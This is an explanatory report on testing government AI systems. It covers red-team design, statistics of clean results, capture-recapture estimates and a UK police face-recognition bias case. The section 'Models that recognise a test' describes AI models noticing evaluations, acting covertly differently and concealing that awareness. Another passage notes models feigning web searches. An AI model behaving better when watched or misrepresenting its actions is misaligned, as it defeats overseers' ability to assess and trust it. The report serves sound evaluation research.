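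The testers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a Wired investigation. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator and a security product. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English. Testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use.

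The figure of 139 comes from press reports. Kennedy and colleagues confirm the design but give no total, and refer to the agency behind the second round only as an undisclosed government partner. The Decoder puts attendance at about 40, which may include people who were on neither team.

A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote a report on the weaknesses they found and that it was never published. The reason is less certain. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the authorities withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee recalled that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

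Representatives of the companies attended, so they could have learned of the flaws in their own products and fixed them. Other organisations that use Llama didn't have that chance. Agencies that rely on NIST's framework also didn't find out at the time which of its categories had confused experienced testers. That part of the report posed no obvious security risk, so NIST could have published it straight away.

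### Choosing the testers

**In-house teams**, like in-house auditors, have full access and can retest after every change. GSA's AI safety team, for example, tests on the agency's own infrastructure and presents its results to a safety board. Such teams can be critical of suppliers. In a report circulated to senior officials, GSA's team concluded that when Grok ran without guardrails, its failures were not limited to rare cases. But Kennedy and colleagues list three common criticisms of in-house teams: their members may know too much about the system to test it blind, may look only for the harms that its developers thought of, and may be too similar to one another.

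**Contractors** bring attack skills that few agencies can afford to keep on staff, and they have usually seen the same flaws in other systems. But the agency pays them and defines the scope, as with any commissioned audit. A contract that covers only the model, or only one week, can leave the riskiest part of a system untested even if everyone reports honestly.

**Peer agencies** can have both security clearance and specialist knowledge. GOV.UK Chat's developers at the Government Digital Service worked with the AI Security Institute and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how the institute has also tested leading models using deep access that Anthropic and OpenAI granted voluntarily. The institute can apply that experience to a small government project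 that could never negotiate such access itself. However, it is not fully independent of the Government Digital Service, because both belong to the same ministry.

**Public red teams** are best at finding what specialists overlook. One of the 30 finalists in NIST's exercise, who has a humanities doctorate, writes in *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to bypass the safeguards. A Singaporean exercise in late 2024 looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, which no single agency's staff could have covered. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three events, raises the question of who gets to define a problem. If the agency writes the list of harms and the public only searches for them, the public supplies free labour but has little say in what counts as a harm.

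Secret systems are the hardest to test publicly, but NIST's two rounds suggest a way to do it. Anyone could compete in the first round, where successful attacks on the meal planner and the spoilers did no harm, and only the best testers went on to the companies' systems. An agency could hold a similar open contest on a harmless substitute system, then offer the winners security clearances or confidentiality agreements. Some winners would be unable or unwilling to accept the terms, but the agency would still choose from a wider pool than its own staff and contractors.

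The agency should look after its testers, whoever they are. Majumdar and colleagues note that repeated exposure to harmful content and habitually thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm.

### What became of the 2024 advice

In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to develop rigorous standards for red-teaming AI before release, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recounts. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, went further in *AI Red Teaming* (July 2024), a memo for whoever won that year's presidential election. MITRE recommended that independent parties red-team every high-risk system before a federal agency acquires it, and again while it is in use. It also wanted agencies to publish the reports where appropriate, and a national centre to collect the lessons.

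That December, participants in CSET's workshop agreed that there were still no best practices. CSET recommended comparing each system with an unguarded version of itself, testing whole systems, and supplementing red teams with limited releases to real users. It also suggested measuring how much an attacker has to change a prompt to get past a new version's defences.

Governments have since been quicker to adopt red-teaming than to make it independent or open. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI plan that July also called for red-teaming, according to The Decoder. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* includes a standing safety team, but that team is in-house, and there appears to be no general federal requirement for independent red-teaming before purchase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify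 and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* still urged the Defense Department to move beyond ad hoc or supplier-led evaluations and to make red-teaming possible before deployment.

Published reports remain rare. CAISI and its partners released a full paper on the hijacking competition, but it covers companies' models, not a government service. For GOV.UK Chat, the UK has published the model version, the names of the testing bodies, a one-sentence summary of their conclusions and the results of the pilots. It does not appear to have published the institute's report. Outsiders would learn much more from even a short table showing the kinds of attack the institute tried, how many times it tried each and how many attempts succeeded before and after the fixes, and the table wouldn't give attackers anything to copy.

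## What can red-teaming establish, and what can it not?

Red-teaming can prove that a flaw exists if the testers make the system fail in a way others can repeat. Finding no flaws proves much less, because there may be some in things the testers didn't try. CSET warns that red-teaming is only an attempt to measure safety, though people often treat it as a guarantee. If an agency announces that it has red-teamed its chatbot, readers still don't know how hard the testers looked for flaws or whether they would have recognised one.

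Red-teaming can prove that a system has a flaw, but it doesn't show how often the flaw will cause harm. That depends on how many people will come across the flaw or look for it.

### How much a clean run proves

Random testing gives a clean result a definite meaning. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of its cases, and a tester draws n cases at random from the kind it will handle in use. The chance that none of them fails is

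(1 − p)^n

The tester wants to know the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean run. By convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The approximation works for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think they never would.

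| Clean random trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures still possible in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

A benefits chatbot that passes 1,000 random trials and then answers 100,000 questions a month could therefore give up to about 300 bad answers a month. The true number may be zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the limit to one bad answer a month, the agency would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which is as many questions as the public asks in three months.

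In the pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempted jailbreaks. By the same arithmetic, if those were a random sample of future attempts, up to 0.6% of future attempts could still succeed. At 100,000 questions a month, if people attempted jailbreaks as often as in the pilots, that would be up to about 11 successful jailbreaks a month.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Testers tend to write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so a system that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction:

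effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each template, and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With 25 versions per template and a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then roughly 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur cautions that using the corrected number in this way is only a rough approximation.

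Readers can't do any of these calculations without the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur looked at nine safety documents published by AI developers and found only one result reported with both exact numbers. That result, in Anthropic's document on Claude 2, was that 4 of 328 prompts drew harmful responses. But the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't work out what share of its answers was harmful.

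Kaur argues that clean results still have some value. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 trials without a failure as one that fails in 1%. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. A modest test can therefore settle whether a chatbot often misstates a benefit rate, but not whether it will, once in a million conversations, tell someone in danger to go home. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials would be weak evidence about failures rarer than about one in 70,000.

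### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate among cases like those in the sample. An attacker, however, looks for a case that fails and then reuses it. If one phrasing in ten million gets past a chatbot's guardrails, 1,000 random trials have a 0.01% chance of including it, but an attacker who has found it succeeds every time. Random trials without a failure therefore can't bound that attacker's success rate, however many are run.

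A red team doesn't choose its attempts at random either, so it can't apply the rule to them. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as one trial. A second trial requires another tester, or the same method restarted with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur considers counting each attempt as a separate trial the easiest way to exaggerate what a red team has shown.

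One trial by a good red team can still be worth a great deal. Suppose the team has a probability q₁ of breaking an unsafe system and q₀ of breaking an acceptably safe one. If it fails to break the system, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of

(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 9. If the unsafe system fails in one case in 1,000 and the safe one half as often, random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the factor is only 1.5, because the team breaks almost every system, safe or unsafe, and its rare failures to do so are weak evidence of safety. Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on real teams.

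The formula explains why a high success rate is weak evidence that a red team is good. In the Gray Swan hijacking competition, attacks succeeded against all 13 models, so the share of attempts that succeeded could distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, but the fact that a model had been broken could not.

To estimate q₁, the agency needs a system with known flaws. It could plant several in a copy of its own system and count how many the red team finds. A team that misses half of the planted flaws has probably missed many real ones, so its clean report deserves little weight. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities for comparison, but almost none publish how often their tests detect those abilities.

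### Estimating what two teams missed

Planting flaws takes work. Another way to estimate how many flaws a red team missed is to have a second team test the system without knowing the first team's results, and then count the flaws that both teams find.

Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

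estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain undiscovered. The more their findings overlap, the larger the share of all flaws they have probably found.

Biologists devised capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count the marked animals in the next catch. According to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*, the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of it on real inspections of requirements documents, treating each inspector as one catch and each defect as an animal.

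The simple formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared flaws were so obvious that any team would have found them. Excluding those 10, the first team found 30 flaws, the second found 20, and they shared only 2. The formula now gives 300 less obvious flaws, so the estimated total is about 310 instead of 100, and the teams have found fewer than a fifth of them.

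Briand and colleagues found that the estimates were usually too low, and that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed correcting it with experience from earlier inspections. An agency with only two red teams should therefore read the estimate as "at least about 100". Even that is imprecise when the teams find few of the same flaws. With 9 shared flaws the formula gives 133, and with 15 it gives 80.

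The estimate can also be too high. If a team of doctors looks for medical errors and a team of hackers looks for leaks, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. Both teams should have the same brief and attack the same version of the system, before anyone fixes what the first team found. Somebody also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. This is harder when testing a chatbot than when reviewing a document, because two very different prompts may exploit one weakness.

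Two AI red teams built on models from different companies may not be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If the red teams also miss the same flaws, the estimate will again be too low.

Agencies that run large exercises already collect the data they need to estimate how much their testers missed. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to crowds of software testers. The US Defense Department's medical exercise had far more testers than Briand and colleagues' minimum. The number of duplicates was not published, but it would have been the best clue to how much the testers had missed.

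### Models that recognise a test

A red team hopes that a system will behave in the test as it will in use. Language models can often tell the two apart. (A logistic regression can't, although its owner can, as Volkswagen's engineers showed.)

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which fresh copies of a model read records of that model's work and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classed at least 98.9% of the records from every standard kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

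There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and either change altered how often the model acted covertly. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will pass more often than it should, so a clean result is weaker evidence than Kaur's formula suggests.

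Testers can't solve this by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether they had been in a test. When asked, the newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%, so it would have looked less aware than its predecessor to anyone who only read what it wrote.

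In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal signals of six openly available models for 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in signals within pairs gave a direction that also distinguished real conversations from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in some of the models, those models wrote more about being tested.

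This evidence is limited. Real conversations differ from test questions in style as well as purpose, so part of the signal may reflect style, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models became more honest. But it does suggest that a model can notice it is being tested without saying so.

According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because its outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. Declining was more useful to the public than a clean report would have been, since readers would have taken the report as evidence of safety.

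The most practical way to keep a model from recognizing tests is to make them look like ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new model then showed signs of recognizing a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A government service could do the same with questions from its pilot. Red-teamers can similarly hide their attacks in realistic files and conversations, but attacks that have to look ordinary leave out the strange inputs a real attacker might try.

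### After the test

A red team's results show only how a defence held up against people who tried to break it before it went live, and attackers can keep studying it afterwards. Kaur distinguishes a system that avoids a kind of harm from one that has only learned to refuse particular wordings. To tell the two apart, the red team should keep one family of attacks secret from the developers until the retest and report that family's success rate separately.

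It is hard to know whether a red team's attacks resemble real ones. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety tests with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users rather than attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks. An agency with a running service has a small private collection in its logs. The 508 jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat, for example, would be a better starting point for its next red team than any public list.

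A system's behaviour can also change between model releases. Williams and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. They note that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those months, which may explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, an agency that tested only when its supplier released a new model would miss much of the change.

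The software around a model matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format, and that testing a model through its plain interface misrepresents how safe it will be as an agent.

### Harms that no single answer reveals

Some harms, such as a gap in how a system treats different groups, can't be seen in any single case. A red team can find a shocking answer that suggests bias, but it can't measure the gap, because it chose its cases for how shocking they were.

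In OpenAI's data, some models used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for information. Someone who noticed this once might have dismissed it as a quirk. OpenAI had to check a large sample of ordinary conversations to establish that it happened 35.2 times per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to whether a new version will behave better or worse in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common after a release. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, much as an agency might reuse its old red-team findings, and the other used the simulated conversations. When the real rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulated conversations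 did so 92% of the time.

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000, about a twentieth of the true rate, probably because the test environment differed from the live one. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. It also can't replace a red team in the search for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

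Outside auditors can make rougher predictions of this kind without seeing an agency's or a company's records. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. But WildChat contains general conversations, so it may work less well for a service that only answers questions about benefits.

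Other harms appear only when people use a system for real purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models that had performed well on tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Is red-teaming worth doing?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red-teaming no longer serves its original purpose. Armies and intelligence agencies used red teams to challenge a plan's assumptions before committing to it. AI developers mostly use them to look for bad outputs from a finished model, possibly years after the decisions that cause the worst failures were made.

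One proposal is to red-team a system at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and who might be worse off if the project succeeds. During design, it asks how staff might come to rely on the system too much. During maintenance, it asks whether anyone would notice a slow decline in performance, and at retirement, what happens to the stored data. Testing the model is a smaller task within this programme, and its results should prompt the team to reconsider the risks of the whole system.

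A red team that questioned the plan for OxRec could have asked in 2018 whether a formula based on Swedish prisoners suited Dutch suspects, and how officers would use the score. An ordinary red team would have found little to attack in a form with thirteen fields.

The proposal's weakness is its breadth. Auditors, peer reviewers and impact assessments already do much of what it includes, or should. If "red-teaming" covers all of that, an agency that says it has red-teamed a system tells the public even less than before. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be hard to coordinate, and they offer no experiment comparing it with narrower testing. The case for testing the complete system, including its tools and staff, is stronger because the results on test formats and agents also support it.

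A harsher criticism is that red-teaming is often for show. Majumdar and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what a red team should cover or how to judge its work. An agency can therefore pick a narrow target, give the testers a week, and announce that the system was resilient. However skilled the testers are, a test is for show if no possible result would change the agency's plans, so outsiders can ask whether the agency wrote down in advance which results would stop the launch. Kaur recommends registering, before testing starts, the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test can detect and the criteria for the decision.

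The best reply to the critics is that red-teaming finds severe flaws early and with little effort, as it did with the jailbreaks in GOV.UK Chat. A tester who thinks like a fraudster may need only an afternoon to find a flaw that random testing would need a million trials to hit, and the agency can fix it before it harms anyone.

A single finding can also justify a delay. Kaur compares the harm of launching an unsafe system with the harm of delaying unnecessarily. If the unsafe launch would do 100 times as much damage, the agency should wait whenever the odds that the system is unsafe are higher than 1 to 100. One repeatable attack that exposes claimants' medical records raises the odds far above that.

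Justifying a launch by the same standard is much harder. Suppose a safe system fails in 0.5% of cases and an unsafe one in 1%, and the agency initially thinks the system is equally likely to be either. It then needs at least 915 random trials without a failure. If the failure rates are instead one in 20,000 and one in 10,000, it needs about 92,000. Red-teaming is therefore much more useful for stopping a bad launch than for approving a good one, and the criticism that it is for show is most convincing when an agency uses it for approval.

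### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Best method | Why a red team isn't enough, or is |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody make it leak? | Red-teaming | One repeatable leak answers the question. If the team finds none, the answer is still open |
| Is it biased on average? | Audit of scores and outcomes | A red team picks unusual cases, which can't show the average |
| How often will it fail in ordinary use? | Random trials on realistic cases | The rule of three works only for random samples |
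| Does the code do what the rules say? | Code review, plus cases worked out by hand | Two errors can cancel out in every test, as they did for some prisoners in OxRec |
| Does it still work after a year? | Monitoring, with a new red-team test after major changes | A red team tests one version at one time |

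## Who decides, and who is told, when the results are bad?

In 2024, a test commissioned by the UK's Home Office, the interior ministry, showed that face-recognition software used by the police made far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police chiefs ordered a stricter setting, dropped it a month later and kept using the software. The public did not see the results until December 2025.

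The software searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that look most like it. Police call this retrospective facial recognition to distinguish it from live systems that scan passers-by. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports around 25,000 searches a month. Cognitec supplies the algorithm.

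### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office hired the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. This was a commissioned audit, because the Home Office chose who would test its own system, although ministers call the test independent. The details of the method and the error rates come from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

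The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with another photograph of the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without one.

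The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and returns only pairs that score above a threshold. The second set of searches should therefore return nothing. The laboratory calculated

false positive identification rate = searches that return someone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

| Threshold | People in the database whom the software found | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
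|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The figures that made the news, 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5%, are the rates at a threshold of 0.80. The last figure means that 5.5% of police searches for a Black person who isn't in the database return somebody anyway. It isn't the share of Black people the software misidentifies, or the share of its matches that are wrong. The person at risk is the one whose custody photograph comes up, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the uploaded picture.

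The average for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The rate for white women was 0.1%, which is why the press reported that the software gets Black women wrong almost 100 times as often.

That ratio is much less certain than the gap itself. The laboratory gives the white rate as 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%. The two numbers are equal when one volunteer accounts for all the false matches, so the white rate probably comes from a single person out of 168. With other volunteers, the ratio could have been very different. But the laboratory calculated that chance alone would produce differences this large between the ethnic groups less than once in 1,000 tests.

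The real database also differs from the one in the test. If its photographs of these six groups are in proportion to recent arrests, about 69% show white men and 1% show Black women. It would then contain about 13 million photographs of white men, over 400 times as many as the test database, but only about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database. Because each extra photograph could show a lookalike, false matches at the same threshold are probably more common in real searches than in the test for every group, though the ratio between groups may be smaller.

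### A fix that lasted a month

| Date | Who learned what, or did what |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office receives the laboratory's first findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias; they then order a stricter threshold, and reverse the order the following month |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
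| October 2025 | The laboratory updates the report for publication |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

Two ministers gave most of the official dates in written answers to parliament: Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, and Jones (2026), in *Police*. Neither minister mentioned the threshold there. Wilding and Boffey reported that part in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, after seeing internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces.

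According to those documents, the stricter threshold greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council gave way.

The forces had a legitimate concern, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads they lost, since a match with the wrong person also counts as a match. In the laboratory, the system found 91.9% of the people in the database even at the strictest threshold in the table. If the police's new setting was within the table's range, most of the lost matches were either false or came from photographs much worse than the laboratory's. These two explanations call for opposite decisions, and the council could have told them apart by checking whether investigations had confirmed a random sample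 of a few hundred lost matches.

The laboratory's figures show who gains and who loses from a stricter threshold. Suppose police run 2,000 searches for each group, half of them for people in the database, and raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

| Group searched for | Correct matches lost | Searches with a false match avoided |
|---|---|---|
| White | 18 | Fewer than 1 |
| Asian | 2 | 38 |
| Black | 24 | 49 |

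The losses affect investigations of both white and Black suspects, but almost all the protection goes to Asian and Black people who had nothing to do with the crime. Police forces notice when a search returns nothing, but someone whose photograph wrongly appeared on an officer's screen usually never finds out, and so can't complain to the council.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use now. But the Home Office's *Summary* gives the success rate at the police's setting as over 99%, and in the laboratory's results only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is already 5.5%.

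Later figures also suggest that the police have not returned to the strict setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face-comparison software, quotes the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match. The comparison with 56% and 14% is rough because the count may include searches of other databases.

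### Do the officers catch the mistakes?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. A trained operator reviews every possible match, then an investigating officer reviews it again. They must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and find other grounds before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance after the test. Wilding and Boffey write that, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

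Human checks make a false match less dangerous, but the laboratory left them out of its test, so its results can't show how many mistakes officers catch. Catching them is hard because the software picks out the faces that look most alike. A force that doesn't investigate whether a match misled it won't find any wrongful arrests to report. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, elected officials who oversee police forces, attribute the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

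The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the technology and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes several findings that undermine the defence. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases this led to "inappropriate investigative action". Officers had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database are still exposed to false matches.

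CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, nobody can later count the people who became suspects because of a false match, so the government may never get a full answer to its question. The data protection regulator had reported similar problems that August, after auditing several forces. It asked for better training, clearer senior responsibility and proper records of how forces use personal information, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

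The other defence is that the Home Office has bought a better algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it and found that police can run it at settings with no statistically significant bias, but they may not use those settings. The laboratory also found no significant difference in Cognitec's false matches at 0.85, and the police chose not to stay at a strict setting. Even a fairer algorithm can't make false matches fall equally on everyone. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

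The replacement is behind schedule. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to trial it with police in early 2026. In a second answer in late March 2026, the same minister, Jones (2026), said in *Police* that the trial would take place "in the coming months" and that any wider launch would depend on the outcome. The inspectors still described a biased algorithm in November, and there is no public sign that forces across the country have switched.

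### Who could have stopped it?

Responsibility was split so that each body could say another was responsible. The Home Office bought the algorithm and paid for the test, but it issues no guidance on thresholds. Jones explains that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. So the person who decides how many false matches are acceptable heads one of the forces that want more leads. The law requires the chief constable to consider equality, but no outsider had to approve the decision to return to the old threshold.

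The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was the obvious outside body to tell. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the day after the report was published, the ICO said it had learned of the bias only the week before, although it met the Home Office and police bodies regularly. Hanson later told parliament that the Home Office had briefed the ICO ahead of publication. Both accounts are accurate, but by the time of that briefing the Home Office had already had the laboratory's first findings for about twenty months.

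A police force can stop using an AI system on its own initiative. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) gives the example of Essex Police, which paused its live facial recognition after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias. A national system is harder to pause because every force relies on it and so has a reason to object.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectorate's report, proposes a law on facial recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The ICO had enforcement powers in 2024 but couldn't use them on findings it had never seen, so the new body's powers will be of little use unless police forces and the Home Office have to send it their test results without being asked.

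As with red-teaming, it also helps to decide beforehand what would count as failure. The council could have ruled in March 2024 that it would use the strictest setting needed to keep the false positive rate below, say, 1% for every group. Forces could still have asked for an exception, but they would have had to argue openly for a higher error rate, and the council would have had to approve it publicly. Without such a rule, the software stayed in use while officials discussed the findings.

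### The American rule: comply or switch it off

The United States has tried to reverse that default. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues management rules to federal agencies, published memorandum M-25-21. It exempts national security systems but covers other "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

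Before launching such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will work in practice. If the supplier won't share its code, model or data, the agency must test it another way, such as by querying the system or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The second option relies on the supplier's honesty. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone who did not work on the system, and get an official to sign to accept the remaining risk. After launch, it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it and offer people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

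Under the rule, the reviewer can be an employee of the same agency, so "independent" review may be in-house. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

The British system's search algorithm dates from a 2021 update, and Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests the following year already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences in performance between racial groups. M-25-21 would have required a federal agency in the Home Office's position to test the system before launch and to get a signature from whoever accepted the risk. But it sets no maximum error rate, so an agency that measured a 5.5% false positive rate, wrote it down, had a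 colleague review it and carried on could have complied in full. The March 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced was stricter on this point, because it told agencies to stop using a system if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

An agency could also argue, as the Home Office did, that a match is only a lead, so the software is not a principal basis for any decision. Given the British inspectors' findings, a regulator should look at what officers do with matches before accepting that argument.

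Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, released that January, lists Mobile Fortify as both high-impact and in use. Immigration officers use the app to photograph people and search for their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, had not finished the impact assessment, which the memo requires before launch. The agency may have finished it by the April deadline, and we can't tell from one system how often others fall short. Outsiders could spot the gap only because the department has to publish an inventory, but the agencies fill in the entries themselves and no outsider has to confirm them.

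### Four ways to publish

Canada requires departments to publish peer reviews before a system launches, while the EU's AI Act requires police and border systems to be listed in a non-public section of the register. An agency that is free to choose has four main options.

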